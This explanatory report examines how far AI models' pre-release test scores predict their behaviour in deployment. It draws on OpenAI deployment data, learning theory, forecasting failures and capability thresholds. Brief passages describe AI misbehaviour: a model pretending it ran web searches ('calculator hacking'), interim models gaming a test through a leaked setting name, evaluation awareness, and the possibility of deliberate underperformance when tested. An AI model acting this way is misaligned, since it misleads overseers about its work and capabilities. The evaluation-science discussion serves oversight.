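# When machine learning can predict an AI model's behaviour in use from its test results

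## What is being predicted, and the three conditions for predicting it

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test it on fixed sets of questions and tasks, score the replies, and use the scores to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. After release, people use the model for their own purposes, often with tools and instructions that the tests did not include. Predicting behaviour in use from test results is therefore a statistical problem of learning from earlier models how test results relate to later behaviour, then applying that relation to a model that has no users yet. Machine learning is an obvious tool for this because it fits predictive rules to past examples.

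*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both test results and behaviour in use for four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. The test results are scores on Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The behaviour in use is the rate of the same misbehaviour in actual ChatGPT conversations. The figures for two kinds of forbidden content are as follows.

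| Model | Sexual content, test prompts failed | Sexual content, per 100,000 replies in use | Hate, test prompts failed | Hate, per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

Users saw two thirds more sexual content after the release of GPT-5.2, although the share of failed test prompts for it had dropped from 6.6% to 3.9%, which suggested they would see less. For hate, the test failure rate and the rate in use moved in the same direction at every release, but by very different amounts. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the test failure rate fell to about an eighth of its former value, while the rate in use fell to a little under half.

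In this report, an *evaluation* is a fixed test or set of tests run on a model, usually before release. *Deployment* is the use of a model, with its tools, instructions and safeguards, by real users or inside a company. The *incidence* of a behaviour is how often it occurs in deployment, for example per 100,000 replies. Measuring it depends on a *grader*, a person or another model that labels whether a reply shows the behaviour.

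Any such forecast involves two models. The *candidate model* is the one the developer is considering releasing. The *predictor* is the statistical model that forecasts the candidate's behaviour. The predictor can be as simple as a straight line fitted to a few points, and it can be wrong about a well-behaved candidate as easily as about a badly behaved one.

What a test score can mean also depends on whether the test measures *capability*, which is what a model can do when pushed, or *propensity*, which is what it tends to do unprompted. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, opens with the point that a developer needs to know both what a model can do and how it will probably behave in the real world. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something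 that could cause severe harm. If the model doesn't produce the behaviour even when testers push at least as hard as any user will, the result sets an upper limit on how often the behaviour will occur in use. If the model does produce it, the behaviour could still occur in use at almost any rate, from never to commonly.

### Incidence as a weighted sum

Sort all the inputs that a deployed model receives into kinds, such as requests for code, homework questions and sexual role-play. The incidence of a behaviour is then

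$$I = \sum_k p_k \, f_k(E)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of inputs that belong to kind $k$, and $f_k(E)$ is the candidate model's failure rate on that kind in environment $E$, meaning the tools, instructions and safeguards around it.

The mix of prompts can change how often a model fails, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 2% of provocative ones. If 95% of prompts are ordinary and 5% are provocative, the incidence of failure is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%. If the provocative share grows to 20%, the incidence rises to 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%, about two and a half times as high.

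By the same arithmetic, a model can do better than its predecessor on a test and still fail more often in use. Suppose the successor fails on 1% of provocative prompts, down from 2%, and on 0.2% of ordinary ones, up from 0.1%. A test made up of provocative prompts shows the failure rate cut in half. But at the 95/5 mix the incidence rises from 0.195% to 0.24%, because the small increase in failures on ordinary prompts affects 95% of the traffic.

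A lopsided test set can't fully explain the sexual-content figures for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues also tried *deployment simulation*, in which they replay past conversations up to a user's message and let the candidate model write the next reply. The method still forecast a fall, even though those conversations were a representative sample of the previous model's traffic, so something else differed between the simulation and the real release.

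### Four ways for the forecast to miss

Both the shares $p_k$ and the failure rates $f_k$ can change between test and use. When only the shares change, statisticians call it covariate shift. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University describe the standard remedy, reweighting. If a kind of prompt is four times as common in use as in the test, each test result of that kind counts four times. The notes add that if the test had only a few prompts of a kind that turns out to be common, the whole estimate depends on those few results. If the test had none, reweighting cannot help. Each $f_k$ is also an average over the prompts of its kind, so a shift within a kind, such as from mild to inventive provocation, alters $f_k$ without changing any $p_k$.

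The failure rates also depend on the environment. During the deployments that Williams and colleagues studied, GPT-5.1 began using its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, which they call calculator hacking. A test without a browsing tool would have measured an incidence of zero, whatever prompts it contained. To separate errors caused by the environment from errors caused by the inputs, they rerun a model already in use on its own real traffic inside the test environment. Because the inputs now match those in real use, any remaining gap between the measured and true incidence comes mainly from the environment.

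The measurement can also change. If the grader differs between test and use, the two numbers no longer measure the same thing. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's test scores because OpenAI's graders had changed since the company first published them. Even a constant grader causes trouble when the behaviour is rare. For example, a grader might catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag one innocent reply in a thousand. With 10 true cases per 100,000 replies, it flags about 109 replies, of which 100 are false alarms. If the number of true cases doubles to 20, it flags about 118, an increase of only 8%. These figures are invented, but the proportions are typical of rare events. For some behaviours, especially deception, the grader also needs to read the candidate model's written reasoning, so it will become less accurate if later models reason less legibly.

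The last source of error is chance. When a behaviour has true rate $p$ and the tester draws $n$ replies, the standard error relative to the rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ (derived in the Carnegie Mellon University notes). If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a sample of 1,000 will contain no instance nine times out of ten, and estimating the rate to within about 10% takes a million replies. OpenAI says the lowest rate at which its own method is practical is one occurrence in 200,000 messages.

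### The conditions

A predictor can bridge test and use when its target is narrow, its data ample and its background stable.

A *narrow target* is an outcome defined precisely enough to be counted the same way before and after release. "Is the model safe?" is too vague to count. "Replies with disallowed sexual content per 100,000 replies" is more precise, but it still needs to specify which conversations and what period. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues chose the period in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release. They counted only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from programs that call the model directly. A forecast that is accurate for the conversations they counted may be inaccurate for other uses of the model.

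Without this precision, a predictor has no definite target to fit, and nobody can establish afterwards whether it was right. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, a document for a Princeton course, list the ill-conceived target among their hypotheses for why prediction fails. The Carnegie Mellon University notes give an example from a neighbouring field, the prediction of violent reoffending. Researchers there must decide whether the outcome is arrest or conviction, whether to measure it within two years or some other period, and whether an unlicensed handgun counts. Different choices can lead to different conclusions from the same records. A court cares about the violent act, and an arrest is only a proxy for it, much as a grader's label is a proxy for harm.

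*Ample data* means enough past cases, with known outcomes, to fit a predictor and check it. If the predictor goes from a model's test score to its incidence in use, each past model supplies only one case, even if the developer has run a million test prompts. Williams and colleagues built a predictor of this kind as a baseline. For each behaviour, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the test scores and incidences of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's incidence from its test score.

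The procedure fits a line with two free parameters to only three points. Applied to the rounded sexual-content figures in the table above, it gives a slope of about −0.96, so a *worse* test score predicts *less* misbehaviour in use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is near 54 per 100,000, but the real figure was 110.2. For hate, the slope is positive, as one would hope, but the forecast is near 19 and the real figure was 39.0. Three past releases are too few to determine how informative the tests are, so these errors don't show that the tests are uninformative.

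Adding more test scores to the predictor makes the shortage worse. The Carnegie Mellon University notes illustrate this with a billion data points spread evenly over a unit cube. The expected number of points within 0.005 of the centre in every direction is ten million with one variable, ten with four, and a hundred-billionth with ten. A developer with a dozen test scores for each of five past models has far sparser data than that, and can make up for it only by assuming in advance that the relation between scores and behaviour has a simple form.

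A *stable background* means that inputs, tools, users and safeguards stay similar enough between test and use for a learned relation to hold. Its absence is called *distribution shift*, a change in the mix of inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The usual safeguard in machine learning, cross-validation, hides part of the data, fits the predictor on the rest and tests it on the hidden part. This does not reveal distribution shift, because the hidden part comes from the same source as the rest. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe a student project in which a classifier sorted microscope images of tissue into healthy and diseased. It did very well under cross-validation but failed on new images. The pathologists had photographed the healthy samples with light from the left and the diseased ones with light from the right, and the classifier had learned to detect the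 direction of the light.

The conditions largely hold in intensive care. In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz discuss a model that predicts circulatory failure in intensive-care patients with up to 90% accuracy. They attribute its usefulness to the narrow setting, where the devices that measure patients' organs stay much the same over time and strict rules govern treatment. Changes in clinic policy or the patient population can still make the model less accurate, but hospitals can usually notice this and retrain it.

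### Google Flu Trends and the stable-world principle

The three conditions have a precedent in the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms do best in "well-defined, stable situations where large amounts of data are available". He states it in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Behavioral Scientist's excerpt from his 2022 book. His main example is a failure in which two of the three conditions were met.

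In 2008 Google's engineers set out to estimate flu-related doctor visits in the United States from people's searches. They went through about 50 million search terms, tried 450 million algorithms and settled on one that used 45 terms. They had plenty of data and a narrow target, the share of doctor visits that were flu-related, which official statistics reported. At first the system, Google Flu Trends, matched the official figures and delivered them sooner. Then swine flu appeared in March 2009 and peaked in October. The algorithm missed the outbreak because it had learned to associate flu with winter.

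The engineers responded by enlarging the model to about 160 terms. The new version did well for a while, then overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google shut it down in 2015. Both the virus and people's search behaviour had changed. Many people looked up flu out of curiosity, and Grote and Buchholz point to heavy news coverage in the autumn of 2013. The same volume of searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of illness. Statisticians call this kind of change in the relation between inputs and outcome concept drift, and reweighting the inputs does not correct it.

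Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared Flu Trends with a simple rule that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Flu Trends by 0.38. (Always predicting zero would have been off by 1.8.) The comparison slightly favours the simple rule, because flu rates change slowly from week to week and the rule would do much worse predicting three months ahead. Still, any elaborate predictor should beat it. The equivalent rule for AI models is to assume that each misbehaviour will be as common under the new model as under the old one, and Williams and colleagues include this among their baselines.

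### What theory guarantees when the data change

Learning theory offers a more formal statement of how far a predictor's error can grow between one setting and another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a predictor $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers. Here it might read a prompt and answer whether the candidate model will fail on it. Leaving sampling error aside for a moment, their bound is

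$$\varepsilon_{\text{use}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{test}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\text{test}, \text{use}) + \lambda$$

The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the *predictor's* error rates in use and in testing, meaning the share of prompts it gets wrong in each setting. They are not the candidate model's failure rates.

The distance $d$ compares test prompts with prompts from use. Any two predictors in the family under consideration disagree with some frequency on each set of prompts, and $d$ is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair can produce. Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart gives an estimate of $d$ without requiring any outcomes. If a classifier of the relevant kind separates them perfectly, $d$ reaches its maximum of 2. The $d/2$ term in the bound is then 1, so the bound allows any error rate. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that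 it is being tested, is a sign that such a separation exists.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single predictor in the family can achieve. It is large when the same prompt leads to failure in one setting but not the other, as might happen if only the released product has a safeguard.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint predictor, $h^*$. The error of $h$ in use is at most the error of $h^*$ in use plus the rate at which the two predictors disagree in use. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in testing plus half the distance. Their rate of disagreement in testing is at most the sum of their errors in testing. Combining these bounds gives the three terms.

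The bound is helpful for thinking about the problem because it shows that a good test score for the predictor is one term among several, but it has serious gaps as a tool for release decisions. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labelled outcomes from use, which the developer lacks before release. Ben-David and colleagues state explicitly that their bounds are relative to this benchmark, not absolute, because they assume no particular relation between the two settings. Measuring the distance also requires a sample of prompts from use, and before release the only such sample comes from people using an older model.

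The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so it does not indicate whether incidence will go up or down. It counts errors per prompt, which is the wrong scale for rare behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three terms are 5%, 10% and 4%, so that the predictor errs on at most 19% of prompts in use. If a behaviour occurs in 0.2% of replies, a predictor that always answers "no failure" errs on only 0.2% of them, which is well within the bound, yet it is useless because it misses every failure.

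Finally, sampling error can outweigh every other term in the bound. With $m$ prompts sampled from each side and a family of predictors with VC dimension $v$ (a standard measure of how flexible the family is), the full theorem adds $4\sqrt{(2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta))/m}$ to the bound, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a very simple family with $v = 10$, ten thousand prompts from each side and $\delta = 5\%$, this term is 0.57, or 57 percentage points of error. With a million prompts from each side, it is still about 7 percentage points.

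### Knowing where without knowing when

One study of armed conflict had a narrow prediction target and data about as rich as such data get. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (working paper by Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019; journal version by Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2022) tested whether local violence in Indonesia and Colombia could be predicted one year ahead. It combined four machine-learning methods and used years of newspaper-based records for small districts, with more than 350 predictive variables in each country.

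They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen place where the event happened than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. For hot spots, places with five or more violent incidents in a year, the AUC was 0.935 in Indonesia and 0.916 in Colombia. For escalations, increases of at least one standard deviation over the previous year, it was 0.841 in Indonesia and 0.798 in Colombia.

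The respectable figures for escalation don't show that the models can warn of a coming flare-up. When Blattman and colleagues removed every variable that changes over time, leaving features such as terrain, remoteness and religious make-up, the AUC for escalations hardly changed (0.840 in Indonesia and 0.768 in Colombia). A model that uses only fixed features cannot predict that next year will be worse than this one. This model identified which places are prone to flare-ups and ranked them high every year. The models did especially poorly at predicting how far a place would depart from its own average.

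The same problem arises when someone scores a predictor of AI misbehaviour across many behaviours at once. In ChatGPT traffic, the incidence of sexual content ranged from 53 to 110 per 100,000 across the four models, and that of extremist content from 0.1 to 4.6. A predictor that ranks sexual content above extremist content will always be right and will look accurate in any pooled statistic, but the developer already knew that ranking. Before a release, the developer needs to know which rates are about to change, so a predictor needs a separate score for how well it predicts those changes.

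### Would more data or larger models remove the need for stability?

One might object that Flu Trends was small by present standards, and that a large enough predictor with enough data could handle changing conditions. This is partly right. If the mix of prompts shifts only among kinds the predictor has already seen many times, only the $p_k$ change, and a predictor with accurate failure rates for every kind can account for that. The Carnegie Mellon University notes include the same concession about covariate shift.

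The conflict study also contains some support for it. When Blattman and colleagues trained on half the districts over *all* years and predicted the other half, data on weather, disasters and commodity prices stopped hurting the forecasts and sometimes improved them a good deal. They explain that the training data now included the same shocks as the test data. In year-ahead forecasts, a shock may have had no precedent in the training data, so longer records should help.

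But they help only with changes that resemble something in the record. Suppose two futures have the same past and differ only from the day of release. In one, users treat the new model like the old one, and in the other, a new tool leads them to make quite different requests. Any predictor trained on the past, whatever its size, gives the same forecast for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Gigerenzer gives a similar answer to the objection, which is that the principle covers any algorithm that uses the past to predict an uncertain future. Flu Trends grew from 45 search terms to about 160 and failed again. Northcott (2019), in *Big data and prediction*, looked at elections, the weather, GDP and the results of economic interventions, and found that big-data methods improved prediction to a limited extent or not at all.

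None of this evidence comes from testing today's largest models as predictors. Narayanan and Salganik ask whether the limits will disappear as data and computing power grow, but they offer only hypotheses. So the case for stability rests more on the argument about the two futures than on measurement. That argument does not rule out a predictor that does better by using outside knowledge, such as what the new tool does and who is likely to want it.

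Collecting more data can work against stability, because it means including older cases. Blattman and colleagues note that the longer a record gets, the greater the concern that the process behind it has changed. In their results, predictions for the final year, which had the most training data, were not reliably the best. The problem is worse for AI models, since a developer who wants to learn from twenty past releases must include products with different tools and users.

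When outcomes arrive continuously, the usual approach is to run several predictors, trained on longer and shorter stretches of the past, and keep shifting weight towards whichever has done best lately. A hospital can do this. A developer can do it only once a model is in use, because there are no outcomes to update on before release.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a government sends troops to a district where it expects violence, the violence may not happen. Similarly, a developer who sees a high predicted rate of some misbehaviour will probably add a filter or retrain the model before release, so the original prediction won't apply to the released version. A prediction therefore has to specify the model and safeguards it covers, and the developer needs a new prediction if either changes.

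## How dangerous-capability evaluations stand against the three conditions

Dangerous-capability evaluations concern harms so severe that a developer can't wait to count them in use.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators first work out how a model could cause harm, for example by helping a terrorist make a pathogen. They then design *proxy tasks*, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful act, and try to get the model's best possible performance on them. This is called *elicitation*, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools or further training. If the model succeeds, which in practice usually means scoring above a threshold, the developer takes some protective action, such as withholding the model until the risk has been dealt with.

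The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follow this pattern. The "High" threshold covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI hypothesises that novices struggle most with laboratory work, especially with the unwritten know-how needed to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. Four sets of questions test for that knowledge.

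| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. OpenAI therefore relies on the last column. This choice matters on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra scores below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. Three of the four scores are above their thresholds, so OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, but it adds that laboratory studies with people may change this conclusion.

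The thresholds come from human experts' scores. The procedure doesn't estimate how many people will try to make a pathogen with Astra's help, or how many will succeed.

### The target is a proxy

Severe harm depends on the user, the safeguards and the circumstances as well as on the model. Suppose that $N$ people a year seriously attempt an attack and turn to the model for help, and that a share $b$ of them get the help they want past the safeguards. An attempt succeeds with probability $s_1$ with that help and $s_0$ without it. The expected number of additional successful attacks is then

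$$H = N \, b \, (s_1 - s_0)$$

In an invented example with 100 people, $b$ = 10%, $s_1$ = 3% and $s_0$ = 1%, the model adds 0.2 attacks a year. If better safeguards cut $b$ to 1%, it adds 0.02. An evaluation of the model without safeguards gives the same score in both cases, because it provides evidence only about $s_1$, and that evidence is indirect.

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning. It represents an inference from test scores as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of additional assumptions, and $I$ is the conclusion. A bolder conclusion from the same scores requires stronger assumptions.

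Astra scored 55.78% on the virology questions. Concluding that it would get a similar share of *similar* questions right requires only what Freiesleben and Zezulka call internal validity. The model must not have trained on the questions, and the questions must be numerous and drawn independently from one source. With 322 questions, the sampling error is then about 5 percentage points either way. Concluding that Astra is good at laboratory troubleshooting in general also requires content validity, meaning that the questions represent that skill, and external validity, meaning that other reasonable tests of it would give consistent results. The results here are not quite consistent, because Astra is far above the expert threshold on the virology test and below it on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI lists both as tests of laboratory capability.

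Concluding that releasing Astra would be dangerous also requires consequential validity. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's weather forecasting example, a policymaker can use benchmark scores to choose between forecasting models only if the scores reflect the consequences of the resulting decisions. For a pathogen, those consequences depend on every term in the equation above.

A proxy can therefore be a narrow target, meaning one that is easy to define and count, and still miss the harm. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars switched to a cleaner mode when they detected a laboratory emissions test. Regulators measured precisely how much pollutant a car emitted under set conditions, but on the road the same cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

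A proxy can also fail to measure the danger it stands for without any cheating. One of OpenAI's new tests for its higher "Critical" biology threshold has a model predict how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry various mammals' receptors, then compares the predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements. The target is very narrow, but OpenAI acknowledges that the task is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands for, since the viruses in the experiment could not replicate and the researchers introduced no new mutations. A model that predicts poorly could still be dangerous in some other way, and one that predicts well could be unable to complete the rest of a weapons project.

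Sometimes the score doesn't even measure the proxy skill. In a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model was given five candidate molecules and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from a software setting whose name contained "single_true". Astra itself scored 0.0%. Naming one candidate at random would presumably be right a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra answered as much as its skill with proteins.

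### The data contain almost no outcomes

To fit a predictor of severe harm, a developer would need past models that led to severe harm and past models that did not. There are almost no recorded cases of severe harm, and a short record without them is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each release independently had a probability $q$ of leading to a catastrophe, the probability of ten releases without one would be $(1-q)^{10}$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 26%. Ten releases without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about one in four per release. The evidence is weaker still because later models are more capable than earlier ones, so the releases are not repetitions of one experiment.

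A record of successful forecasts could make up for some of this. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that no such record existed, and that dangerous models might arrive before there had been enough generations of models to build it. OpenAI has since compared forecasts with real traffic (Williams and colleagues), but only for misbehaviour common enough to be counted.

The thresholds also rest on small samples. OpenAI set the TroubleshootingBench threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends on two or three people. OpenAI says that choosing a threshold was difficult for three of the four current Critical tests in biology, and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

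The tests don't last long either. OpenAI thinks two of its four High tests may be saturated, meaning that models score too well on them for the results to tell one model from the next. It is retiring two of its three older Critical tests and has added three new ones. Replacing a worn-out test is sensible, but it leaves a predictor with fewer past scores to learn from, perhaps those of only the latest two models instead of five.

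### The background includes people who adapt

Google Flu Trends failed partly because people's searches changed for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Attackers, by contrast, change their behaviour to get past whatever the developer has built, so Gal advises treating every evaluation as adversarial. He met this problem in a competition he helped run, in which AI systems marked tumours on brain scans. A scoring rule that penalised systems only for marking healthy tissue would have rewarded one that never found a tumour. The organisers closed the loopholes they could think of, but participants found more, and they had to revise the rule for the following year.

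Tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, have the same weakness when the prompts are fixed. OpenAI points out that its older models do badly on its fixed set because it contains attacks written to defeat earlier models. A newer model scores better partly because the attackers had not yet studied its weaknesses, as they will after release. OpenAI tries to allow for this by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training, and by running a separate test in which attackers adjust their approach over several messages.

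A refusal rate also doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed over repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra has a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreaks. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once with probability $1 - 0.915^{10}$, or about 59%. But real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse one request every time and grant another every time, and OpenAI may detect an account that keeps trying. The attacker's true chance could therefore be well above or below 59%.

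The safeguards can change as much as the attackers can. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen conversations in the released product, and it expects to adjust those safeguards after launch. It also plans to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities to more defenders over time. Each of these steps alters $b$ but not the test scores. If someone steals the model's weights (the files that contain everything it has learned), the developer's outer safeguards no longer apply.

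### Ten assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions that must hold for a passed evaluation to justify confidence that a model is safe. Three concern existing models. The other seven concern future models, whose abilities developers try to anticipate by testing for *precursor capabilities*, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart also distinguish misuse by people from harm by *autonomous* models, which act without anyone directing them to do harm.

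| Assumption | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomous models |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse; unclear how for autonomous models |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full capabilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for autonomous models |
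| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered the routes open to the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomous models |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous capability can't arise without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities in full | Same difficulties as for existing models |
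| Enough extra computing power separates precursor from danger for a test to fall in between | No; nobody can predict the size of the gap |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from the evaluations are accurate | No track record |

Evaluations for misuse do better on all three conditions than evaluations for dangerous autonomous behaviour, because evaluators need to find only what human attackers could find. An autonomous model might use a route that no person has thought of, or perform badly on purpose when it recognises a test.

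The assumptions about precursors matter most to a developer deciding whether to *train* a larger model. If a precursor and a dangerous skill share a common cause, they may appear together, and the warning would then come too late. The precursor tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, are directly relevant to whether this happens.

Regulators can use the list of ten assumptions to decide what to ask developers for, though it doesn't prove that evaluations fail. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and defend their assumptions, and stop development if they can't. That last demand is severe, since by their own account a developer could not currently defend several of the ten.

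### A lower bound on capability

In Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the argument is that a test can establish a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Let $c(e)$ be a model's success rate at a task under elicitation method $e$. The model's capability is the highest $c(e)$ over all possible methods. Evaluators try only some of them, a set $T$, so they observe

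$$\max_{e \in T} c(e) \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } e} c(e)$$

The gap between the two sides can be very large. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better *scaffold*, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, and the model exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

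For misuse, an upper limit on what a model can do needs to cover only the methods that attackers will find. Barnett and Thiergart therefore accept that evaluators who match every attacker can, in principle, establish one. Evaluators can use a version of the model without safety training or train it further for the dangerous task, which outsiders usually can't do. But Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out what the model can do. A nation state may also have specialists whom the evaluators can't match.

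The claim goes too far if it means that a failed task is hardly evidence at all. How much a failure counts depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If their elicitation is good enough that a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%, which is informative but not proof. If the elicitation is so weak that a capable model would fail 95% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 49%, which is almost no reassurance.

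The lower bound can also be wrong, since a model may have seen a task's answer in training (contamination). Barnett and Thiergart nonetheless write that completing a task conclusively establishes the capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Barnett and Thiergart also say that a capability shown in one setting may not carry over to another.

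### When a lower bound is enough

A lower bound on the model's capability is enough to justify adding protection. If a model has broken into a well-defended system in a test, the developer has reason to restrict access, however many people would want to do the same. A decision to go without a protection needs an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody will get much more out of the model than the evaluators did. Any decision that weighs harm against benefit, such as how many legitimate requests a filter may block, needs at least a rough forecast of harm.

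OpenAI made the first kind of decision about Astra's cyber abilities, and then another kind. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. Before reaching a firm finding, OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored its use for risky actions and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

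On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These demonstrations give a lower bound on what Astra can do, but the threshold is defined in terms of "many" critical systems. OpenAI made a judgement, though a cautious one, in generalising from a browser and an operating system to many critical systems.

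There is a strong argument for using thresholds against harms with no past record. People who favour them can point to August as a case where a threshold made prediction unnecessary. OpenAI could guard against possible misuse of Astra without estimating how many attackers would use it or what damage they would do, and without past catastrophes to learn from. A threshold also still works if attackers change their methods, because it doesn't depend on how they behaved before.

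But a developer makes a forecast as soon as it decides that a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI released Astra two days after the finding, on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is a claim about what will happen in use. Releasing a model that stays below a threshold requires a similar claim. Barnett and Thiergart describe the implicit assumption that if evaluators can't get a model to do the proxy tasks, it is unlikely to have the dangerous capability and will therefore be safe to deploy. Setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of experts also involves a forecast, because it assumes that novices start to get meaningful help at around that level.

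If tests never give an upper bound on a model's capabilities, a developer that always acts on what it can't rule out would have to give every model the highest protection. OpenAI doesn't apply the rule that way. In biology, Astra was below all four Critical thresholds, in one case scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. The same system card describes evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities. The two statements are compatible only if OpenAI also believes that better elicitation would not have closed the gap.

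Anthropic has had to make this kind of negative judgement about biological and chemical weapons. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes two levels. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns the development of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

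The finding for Opus 5.5 therefore relies on the one for Mythos 5.1. In its outside review of that earlier finding, MCNAIR emphasises how much the finding depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labour, which a developer can't repeat many times. In June 2026 Anthropic had already said that the same judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models. The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, the older wording concerned assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new wording concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but anyone comparing findings from before and after it needs to check that they address the same question.

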